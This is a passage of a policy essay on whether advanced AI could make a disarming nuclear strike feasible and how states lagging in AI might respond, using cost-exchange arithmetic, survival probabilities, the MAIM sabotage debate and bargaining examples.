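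The attacker's chances also depend on when it strikes. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of submarines at sea. In a crisis, when a government has more reason to consider a disarming strike, the launchers disperse and more submarines leave port, which makes the strike harder.

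### Better aim and better sensors

This worry predates modern AI. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States would soon be able to destroy Russia's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. They renewed their warning about nuclear danger seventeen years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Pimpale draws on their work but thinks their 2006 model made several optimistic assumptions.

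In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that hardening and hiding protect weapons less than they used to. They calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance by 2017, largely because accuracy had improved. Satellites, drones and other sensors had also become much better at monitoring large areas.

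An accurate weapon can be smaller and still destroy its target. Citing Lieber and Press, Pimpale suggests that very low-yield warheads could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order such a strike. But that estimate covers only deaths in the country attacked. A single large warhead fired at a city in retaliation could kill many more people than the strike.

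AI could help most with sensing. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software trained on pictures of missile trucks could search the images quickly. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this is in many ways a proven use of AI, although he doubts that it would make a disarming strike possible. At sea, AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites that might detect a submerged submarine's wake. Pimpale also suggests using satellites that scan the water with lasers, and underwater drones that follow a submarine once a satellite has found it.

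Cyber operations are harder to judge because both sides keep their networks secret. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright but could use AI to find flaws that would let it confuse or delay the system. Even a short delay would help the attacker because it needs time to hit its other targets. The defender can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws first.

### The cost-exchange argument

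Pimpale mainly argues that the requirements for a disarming strike are physically possible to meet, but have always been too expensive at the necessary scale. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it.

Suppose Corland can build another missile for $1 million and Arvia needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. Arvia must spend ten times as much as Corland, so it can't win by building defences. Now suppose AI cuts the price of Arvia's interceptor to $100,000, while Corland, which lacks that AI, still pays $1 million per missile. Arvia can now stop each new missile for a tenth of its price, so Corland can no longer protect its deterrent by building more missiles.

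Pimpale's prices are illustrative. Real intercontinental missiles and the interceptors meant to stop them cost tens of millions of dollars each, or more. His example also requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, but he predicts in the same article that AI could cut military costs by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold, by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, so neither side would have an advantage.

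Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on producing what they sell. If AI eliminated the first two expenses, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of the old level. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes materials, welding and assembly as well as engineering.

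Pimpale's best reply is that the price of materials and parts also includes the cost of a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Large orders would also spread the cost of design over more units. A tenfold fall in price is therefore conceivable for some equipment, but he gives much less support for a hundredfold fall.

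The ratio also depends on how many interceptors it takes to stop one missile. Pimpale puts the success rate of the 44 American interceptors at 55 per cent each. At that rate, Arvia would need four interceptors for about a 96 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. At his lower price, four would cost $400,000, still less than the missile. But if the missile also released ten decoys that looked identical to the warhead, Arvia would have to fire at eleven objects and would need 44 interceptors, as many as the United States has. It would then spend $4.4 million to stop a $1 million missile.

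His scenario has about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. These would cost $10 billion in total at $100,000 each and $1 trillion at $10 million each, so the plan depends on the price falling. He sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038 and estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare once its lead in AI was large enough.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
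| AI does much of the work of writing software | Programmers already use it widely | Partly observed |
| AI does most electrical and mechanical design | AI companies have begun training for it | Forecast |
| Military equipment becomes at least ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s | Much of the present cost is office work | Forecast |
| Satellites and drones track submarines across the oceans | Radar can detect wakes in some conditions | Forecast |
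| The leader builds everything within two to five years | The United States is pursuing radar satellites and space-based interceptors | Forecast |
| The rival fails to adapt in time | None yet | Forecast |
| The leader's government is willing to use or threaten the strike | None yet | Political judgement |

The argument depends on all five forecasts coming true. If each had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had come true, the chance of all five would be only about 17 per cent. The 70 per cent is invented, and different figures would change the result greatly. A government that relied on its nuclear weapons would still take a 17 per cent chance seriously.

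### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose Corland has 1,000 warheads and Arvia destroys 99 per cent of them. Corland launches the remaining ten, and Arvia's defences stop each one with 95 per cent probability. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one arrives is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40 per cent.

To reduce that risk to 1 per cent, Arvia would need a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each of the ten warheads. If its first strike destroyed only 90 per cent of the arsenal, 100 warheads would survive. On average five of them would arrive, and at least one almost certainly would.

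This calculation treats each interception as independent, but real failures often happen together. A decoy that works against one interceptor may work against all of them, and if a submarine escapes, so do all its warheads. In every row of the next table, half a warhead gets through on average, but the failures cluster differently.

| What can go wrong | Chance that at least one arrives | Average number arriving when any do |
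|---|---|---|
| Ten warheads survive; each interception is independent | 40% | 1.2 |
| Ten warheads survive; the whole defence fails one time in 20 | 5% | 10 |
| One submarine with 100 warheads escapes one time in ten; each interception is independent | 10% | 5 |
| The same submarine escapes one time in ten; the whole defence fails one time in 20 | 0.5% | 100 |

Clustering makes it less likely that anything gets through, but the damage is much worse if something does. A government might find the last row tempting if it cared only about its odds of escaping unharmed, but that row also carries a one-in-200 chance of the worst outcome, 100 nuclear explosions on its territory.

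Arvia also couldn't be sure of its success rates. If its defences really stopped 70 per cent of warheads instead of 95, the chance of at least one of ten getting through would be 97 per cent. Arvia could test single interceptors but could never rehearse the whole attack against Corland's real forces.

Experts disagree about how much damage would deter the leading country, which is a political question. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, reject the pursuit of superiority and trace it partly to confusing deterrence with compellence. The main evidence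 against them is Kroenig's finding that the side with more warheads did better in past crises.

### Why sceptics expect weapons to survive

Seawater blocks most radar and other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels much further, but the ocean distorts it, and shipping is adding background noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that in 2009 two carrying nuclear missiles, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic. Winter-Levy cites work by the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

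Horowitz adds that underwater drones are small, carry little power and communicate poorly. Monitoring even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take a huge number of sensors, which would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. Pimpale could answer that AI will also speed up research on batteries and electronics. That may be right, but his argument would then depend on another forecast.

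The defender can also respond, often with simple measures that don't need frontier AI. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or play recordings of a submarine underwater. It can also drive its launchers faster, and doubling a truck's speed roughly quadruples the area where it could be when a weapon arrives. Pimpale accepts that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects the attacker's better AI to find countermeasures faster. His own reasoning about cost weakens this argument, because a dummy truck costs far less than the satellites and warheads needed to deal with it.

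AI can also help with deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". A lagging state might use even a second-rate system to plan where to place decoys and how to move its real launchers. Geist also thinks some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy mentioned this claim to 80,000 Hours but was not sure he would go that far.

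AI could also help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on what the enemy's decoys look like. A rival could hide its decoys, or behave misleadingly during missile tests to spoil the data. It could also avoid the defences. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile interceptor could stop.

An attacker can't safely test its cyber weapons on a rival's real nuclear network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. The attacker would have to use a model of the network built from incomplete intelligence. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk the country's safety on a claim that nobody could check.

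Military projects are also slow for reasons AI can't easily remove. Suppose a new defence system takes ten years, four for design and six for building and testing. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the system still takes 6.4 years. Pimpale acknowledges this limit and expects experiments to become the bottleneck. The armed forces would then have to adopt the new system, and adoption took years with Project Maven.

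Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They argue that the rival may be vulnerable for a time if the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than the rival can adapt. They told 80,000 Hours that the risk could be greater when AI analyses data a state already collects, because the rival would see no new satellites or interceptors and might not know that anything had changed.

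The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a slight lead would give a decisive advantage, and suggest that this may require being many stages of development ahead. They also think such a lead would be hard to keep, since rivals could steal the leader's models. This is more reassuring for China than for Russia, which is short of compute.

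The sceptics have the stronger case on submarines and on defence against a large attack. Pimpale's case is strongest for silos and for launchers caught in their garrisons, where the attacker mostly needs accuracy and speed. But an attacker has to solve every part of the problem, so the hardest part matters most.

### Russia, China and North Korea

The same attack would leave the attacker with very different risks of retaliation depending on the size of the victim's arsenal. If the attacker destroys 99 per cent of the warheads and stops 95 per cent of the rest, each warhead has a one-in-2,000 chance of surviving and reaching its target. If it destroys 90 per cent and stops 80 per cent of the rest, the chance is one in 50. The table shows the results of both attacks for four stockpiles.

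| State | Warheads | At least one arrives: 99% destroyed, 95% stopped | At least one arrives: 90% destroyed, 80% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| China | 620 | 27% | Over 99.9% |
| Pakistan | 170 | 8% | 97% |
| North Korea | 60 | 3% | 70% |

These figures assume that failures are independent. They also assume that every surviving warhead can reach the attacker, but Pakistan's weapons and many of North Korea's cannot. The figures include stored warheads, which a state might not be able to load after an attack. They are useful for comparing arsenals but do not predict the result of a war.

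Russia lags far behind in AI, but the number and variety of its nuclear weapons protect it well. They are in silos, on trucks spread across a vast country, on submarines and on bombers. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on missile defences that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Pimpale treats Russia mostly as a possible target, because he expects its armed forces to depend on open models several years behind the frontier.

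A surprise attack could destroy many of China's stored warheads before China loaded them onto missiles, though its loaded silos and submarine patrols reduce that danger. Pimpale considers China the only country besides the United States that could attempt a disarming strike. China can also use advanced AI to protect its forces to a greater degree than Russia or North Korea can.

North Korea is the most exposed of the three. It has few warheads and a small territory, and Lieber and Press used it as an example in 2017 to show how radar satellites and drones could watch the roads that mobile launchers use. Existing American defences might also stop a small salvo. If ten warheads without decoys survived and the United States fired four interceptors at each, the chance of at least one warhead getting through would be about 34 per cent at Pimpale's success rate.

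But North Korea can also retaliate against Seoul and Tokyo, which are much closer and within range of many more of its missiles. This may help explain why it has been so hard to coerce. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet have had little success in forcing it to give way on issues it cares about. The threat of retaliation has worked even though North Korea could not be certain its weapons would survive.

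Pakistan's position depends less on the AI leaders because its main rival, India, also lags in AI. The danger to Pakistan's nuclear forces would grow if the United States gave India advanced AI for tracking launchers.

### When a government feels vulnerable

A government may believe its nuclear weapons are vulnerable even when they are safe. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought that automation was more likely to appear to improve counterforce attacks than to actually improve them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2018 work by Geist and Andrew Lohn for RAND to support the claim that the mere impression of such a capability might undermine deterrence. Shanahan, a retired American general who led Project Maven, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI which reliably found submarines could erode a state's confidence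 in its ability to retaliate.

Russia has reacted before to fears that its nuclear forces might be vulnerable. When Lieber and Press published their argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006, the former acting prime minister Yegor Gaidar wrote that it had an explosive effect in Russia, where many people took it for official American policy. In 2018 Putin unveiled Poseidon and several other new weapons as an answer to American missile defences. The United States had 44 long-range interceptors at the time, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Putin may also have wanted prestige, or protection against better defences in future, so the weapons do not prove that he thought Russia was already vulnerable.

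Horowitz expects attitudes to AI to swing between overconfidence and scepticism, as they usually do with a new technology, and to start with overconfidence. At that stage, Arvia might overestimate its ability to track Corland's launchers and so take more risks in a crisis. Corland might believe the same exaggerated claims and fear an attack that Arvia could not carry out. Horowitz stresses that there is still too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

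He expects governments that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more risks with AI, and mentions North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted by automation. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, adds that a state which thinks its command systems are vulnerable may cut steps from its launch process. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, also expect states to take dangerous measures if advanced AI threatens their deterrents.

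Fear of a disarming strike could therefore change a government's behaviour years before such a strike became possible. Pimpale expects this too, because rivals can watch the leader build satellites and interceptors. He says the United States will launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Russian planners will have to decide how to respond long before anyone knows whether such satellites can find a submarine.

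## What might a nuclear power do if it fell far behind in AI?

A government that expects its nuclear weapons to become vulnerable has some time to react, because a rival needs years to build the satellites and interceptors for a disarming strike. Pimpale lists three options: enlarge the arsenal and raise its alert level, narrow the AI gap, or negotiate a treaty. The government could also get help from another AI power, or decide it can live with the gap. These options are mostly compatible, so a worried government might try several at once.

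### More weapons, or better hidden ones

Pimpale expects that building a larger arsenal would work for a while, since the attacker would have to match every addition. He doubts that a lagging state could afford to keep building for long if AI made the attacker's weapons much cheaper.

Hiding warheads can preserve a country's ability to retaliate better than building more of them. Suppose Corland has 170 warheads, and Arvia could destroy 99 per cent of them and intercept 95 per cent of the rest. The chance that at least one gets through is 8 per cent, and doubling the arsenal raises it only to 16 per cent. If Corland instead hid half of its 170 warheads so well that half of the hidden ones survived, the chance would be 89 per cent.

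Fearon describes extreme ways of hiding nuclear weapons in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume. Missile submarines could patrol a large lake such as Baikal, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's country, where missile defences would be useless against them. But if the rival found one, it could start a war. Scattered weapons are also harder to guard.

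SIPRI's estimate of Russia's arsenal rose from about 4,300 warheads to 4,400 during 2025, and its estimate of North Korea's rose from 50 to 60. In October 2025 Putin announced tests of Poseidon and of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could also get around missile defences. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

AI probably explains little of this. Russia began developing both weapons long before the current AI boom, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025) attributes the renewed debate about nuclear targeting to China's build-up, Russia's nuclear threats and NATO's response.

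### Launching sooner

Launch on warning costs less than new submarines, but it doesn't protect warheads in storage. It also has to be very fast, because a submarine missile on a low, flat path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, according to Pimpale.

The main danger is a launch in response to a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. If one alarm a year looked serious, and each had a one-in-500 chance of causing a launch, the chance of a mistaken launch within 20 years would be about 4 per cent.

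Russian policy already allows launch on warning. Under the nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024, Russia may consider using nuclear weapons if:

- it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies
- an enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces or facilities abroad
- an enemy acts against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response
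- conventional aggression critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus
- it has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles, drones or other aerospace weapons have set off and are crossing its border.

The condition about critical sites covers attacks of any kind on nuclear forces and their command, so a cyberattack that cut the links between Moscow and its missile forces could qualify. This condition and the one about ballistic missiles were already in the 2020 version. The condition about aerospace weapons is new, and the one about conventional aggression is broader, since the 2020 text required a threat to the state's existence.

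The doctrine permits Russia's leaders to use nuclear weapons but does not oblige them to. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to destroy or damage several nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the attack left Russia's missiles and submarines intact, so Russia's restraint is weak evidence of how it would react if it thought it was losing its ability to retaliate.

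A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike could also automate retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known precedent. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. A 2022 North Korean law goes further by requiring an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command.

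Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. Threats backed by an automated system sometimes did better still, but not consistently. Among the public, automated threats also increased support for military spending compared with vague threats.

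The experiment concerned a threat made in support of an invasion. Such a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is much easier to believe. The main benefit of automation for a lagging state would be the ability to retaliate even if its leaders were killed. The main risk would be that a software error could start a nuclear war.

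### Why waiting can look worse than fighting

A state that is losing strength may want to act while it still can. A stronger state could offer a generous settlement to prevent this, but the offer is worth little if the stronger state can take everything back later. Fearon identified this commitment problem in 1995.

Suppose Corland and Arvia dispute a prize worth 1 in every period, and each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Owning the prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Corland has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war now, but Arvia's progress in AI will cut that to 15 per cent after one period.

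| | If war costs Corland 1 | If war costs Corland 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting now | 0.40 × 10 − 1 = 3.0 | 0.40 × 10 − 3.5 = 0.5 |
| Fighting one period later | 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.15 × 10 − 3.5 = −2.0 |
| Best peace Arvia can offer | 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 | At least 1 |

If war costs 1, Arvia can give Corland the whole prize for the first period. After that, it needs to offer only 0.5, because Corland could get no more by fighting. The best peace is therefore worth 1.45 to Corland, while fighting now is worth 3.0. Arvia would promise more to avoid a war, but Corland has no reason to believe it would keep the promise.

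If war costs 3.5, fighting now is worth only 0.5 to Corland. Arvia can offer more than that by giving Corland the whole prize for one period, even if Corland gets nothing afterwards. With these odds, Corland prefers war whenever it costs less than 3.

The speed of the decline also matters, because a state can bargain through a slow decline but may fight over a sudden one. If Corland's chance fell only to 35 per cent and war reduced its payoff by 1, the best peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, which is better than fighting.

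The loss from a nuclear war would be far greater than 3 in almost any dispute, so the example gives Corland no reason to start one deliberately. The example applies better to actions that seem likely to bring only small losses, such as a cyber campaign or a limited attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could tempt a state to attack preventively, and whether a state might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI.

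A treaty could help if it limited what the leader could do later, for example by capping its interceptors or the compute it uses for military research. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign a treaty that benefited only the lagging side. The lagging side may also refuse a treaty that makes its inferiority permanent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites work that explains the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan this way. The 1946 American plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

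### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Corland could also try to stop its decline by holding back Arvia's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence based on threats to hold back a rival's AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They focus on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

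*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate all others, and that its rivals could not trust it to refrain. The paper concludes that they would therefore sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of action before the feared weapon exists.

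The sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, eventually, wider hostilities. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain in advance which projects they would attack, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers.

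Most of the debate has been about the United States and China, which could each sabotage the other's AI projects. A country such as Russia has nuclear arms but no leading AI project to lose, so the United States would have to punish its sabotage in some other way. Russia would also face two leaders, and if it crippled only the American projects, it would help China take the lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. They offer this as a reason for setting rules for sabotage, but it also means that an understanding between the United States and China could exclude a dangerous third party.

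### Could a third state make the threat work?

Russia would first have to detect the danger. Satellites can show it where data centres are, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively little compute. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this surprise with the first Soviet nuclear test, which the United States detected by collecting radioactive particles from the air.

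Spies could fill some of the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and Russian intelligence hackers were reading the emails of senior Microsoft staff by early 2024. But Russia would also need experts who could tell a decisive advance from an ordinary one, and many of its AI specialists have emigrated. Without enough of them, it could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

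Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the danger. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that this is circular because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, but needs a believable threat to obtain inspections. This objection is especially strong for Russia, which has less to offer in return than China.

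Russia would then have to do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. Pimpale mentions disrupting chip supplies, corrupting training data and sabotaging training runs. MIRI expects such attacks to delay a project but not stop it, because developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached.

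Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money and time protecting itself. Delay could also help with the commitment problem. If sabotage made Corland's decline gradual instead of sudden, Corland might be able to bargain instead of fighting. But it would have to keep sabotaging Arvia as Arvia's AI improved its defences, and each attack could provoke retaliation.

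Physical attacks would be more reliable but far more dangerous. A Russian missile strike on a data centre in Texas, for example, would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The Ukrainian and Iranian drone strikes of 2026 showed that data centres are vulnerable, but they were part of wars already under way. No nuclear power is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project to protect its own deterrent.

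That risk also makes the threat hard to believe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM's threat is not credible unless it includes nuclear use, and that the theory has no clear threshold for acting. Demanding that Arvia stop its research is also compellence, for which past nuclear threats have been unreliable. But a government that expected to lose its deterrent would have much more at stake than most governments that have made such threats.

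Hendrycks and Khoja do not think that deterrence needs a precise threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the grid. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that states may be unable to tell who attacked them, and his colleague Oscar Delaney raises the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reject it, pointing out that the fear of losing a project can deter a state whoever the saboteur is.

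The reply about attribution is convincing for covert sabotage, but it doesn't help Russia much if Russia wants to change US policy by making a threat. Vague thresholds are also riskier for a third state. The United States and China have many reasons to keep talking to each other about AI, but they could ignore Russia's warnings because neither treats it as an important player in the field.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the whole AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks. This would make sabotage less tempting, but it would also take away one of the few non-nuclear ways a lagging state has to slow the leader. The lagging state might then rely more on its nuclear forces.

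### How rare is preventive attack?

States have often worried that a rival would become too strong, but they have rarely attacked to prevent it. The closest parallel to an attack on an AI project is an attack on a nuclear programme. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway. He describes only two, Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, as coming out of the blue. In June 2025, after he wrote, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

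Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes more often than they have done it. President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined attacks on nuclear programs that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. It found that states were more likely to attack when they felt highly threatened, and that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them. The finding about deterrence is in tension with Fuhrmann's own account of individual cases, in which the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe.

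The finding about retaliation is also a poor guide to an attack on the United States, because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets that had no nuclear weapons. There are far fewer cases involving nuclear-armed targets. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither government attacked. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant during the 1991 Gulf War and missed.

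Most states that successfully attacked another country's nuclear programme were stronger than their target and had few sites to hit. The programmes in Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility. But American AI companies have many data centres and can rebuild or rent capacity elsewhere. A lagging state such as Russia would also be attacking a stronger opponent.

An open, unprovoked strike on American data centres therefore looks unlikely. The record is weaker evidence against covert sabotage, because governments can keep such operations secret and the databases may miss them.

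### Help from another AI power

A lagging state can reduce its disadvantage without confronting the leader if another AI power is willing to help. Belmar could supply Corland with chips and models, help protect its command networks from intrusion, or share satellite warnings of an attack. Belmar might help because Corland's arsenal forces Arvia to divide its attention.

Russia has started to look to China for help with AI. In an order published at the start of 2025, Putin told his government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI. Sberbank is also interested in Chinese chips, and the use of Chinese models in Russia is growing. In May 2025, the two governments issued a joint statement criticising Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. But none of this commits China to giving Russia its best military AI.

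Depending on Chinese AI would also create a commitment problem for Russia. Once Russia had built its systems around Chinese technology, China could raise its price or withdraw support during a crisis. Because the two countries share a long border, a Chinese AI system with access to Russian command networks could also become a threat if relations soured. Russia was once the one offering expertise, and in 2019 Putin said it was helping China build a missile warning system.

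Britain and France have easier choices because the leading AI power is their ally. In South Asia, outside help could reduce one country's lag in AI but alarm its rival. Pakistan, for example, might respond to American help for India by putting its nuclear forces on higher alert.

### Accepting the gap

Fearon makes the best case for doing comparatively little. He argues that even very advanced AI would not make it safe to invade a state that could still destroy some of the attacker's cities. Before nuclear weapons existed, a state like North Korea would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally, but North Korea's arsenal now makes invading it extremely dangerous.

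He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the issue. Corland could therefore fall behind in every area of AI and still have a good chance of resisting demands that threatened its survival.

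Accepting the gap would hurt Corland more on lesser issues. Fearon concedes that the first state to exploit advanced AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, where its opponent's nuclear threats are harder to believe. Corland would also remain exposed to hacking, propaganda and economic pressure. It would still have to maintain its nuclear forces, because Fearon's argument depends on their surviving an attack. Keeping them safe might require better communications, more decoys and regular changes to its launchers' locations.

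## Could uneven strengths restrain rivals or help them reach agreements?

Besides hardening its forces or sabotaging its rival, a nuclear power that lags in AI can bargain, and uneven strengths may help it do so. Suppose Arvia leads in AI and Corland matches it in nuclear arms. Arvia can't use its lead to conquer Corland without risking its own cities, and Corland can't use its warheads to obtain chips. Neither can dominate the other, and each has something the other wants.

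### Exposure as a restraint

A state that leads in every domain can pressure a rival without much fear of the response, but a state that is weak in one domain has to consider what the rival might do there.

The trade conflict of 2025 is an example of this restraint. In April the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, began requiring export licences for several of these metals, which are used in motors, missiles and electronics. Within weeks, shortages stopped production at some car factories abroad. The two governments agreed a truce in May, and in July the United States let Nvidia resume sales of one of its weaker AI chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to the agreement on rare-earth magnets. The United States was far ahead in AI chips, but its dependence on Chinese minerals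 gave it a reason to compromise.

This kind of exposure also gives both sides a reason to escape it. The Pentagon bought a stake in an American rare-earth producer that summer, and China kept building its own chip industry. By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were ordering few of them, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Access to American chips gives Washington less leverage if China no longer wants them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that the truce is due to expire by 10 January 2027 and that American officials complain China has not fully loosened its mineral controls.

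Vulnerability to nuclear attack is harder to escape, but it does little to restrain hacking or export controls, because a nuclear threat over them is hard to believe. Two states with identical strengths could also destroy each other, so restraint doesn't require a mismatch. A mismatch does give the two states something to trade, because they want different things.

### Missile defence in exchange for an end to sabotage

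In Keohane and Nye's overall-structure explanation, issue linkage helps strong states get their way. Linkage can also help both sides by combining concessions on separate issues into one deal.

Suppose Corland fears Arvia's missile defences, and Arvia fears that Corland will sabotage its AI projects. The table gives invented values for a deal in which Arvia gives up the defences and Corland gives up sabotage.

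| Concession | Cost to the state making it | Value to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia limits its interceptors | 2 | 5 |
| Corland stops sabotaging Arvia's AI | 3 | 4 |

Neither state would make its concession alone, since Arvia would lose 2 and Corland would lose 3. If both concede, Arvia gains a net 4 − 2 = 2 and Corland gains a net 5 − 3 = 2.

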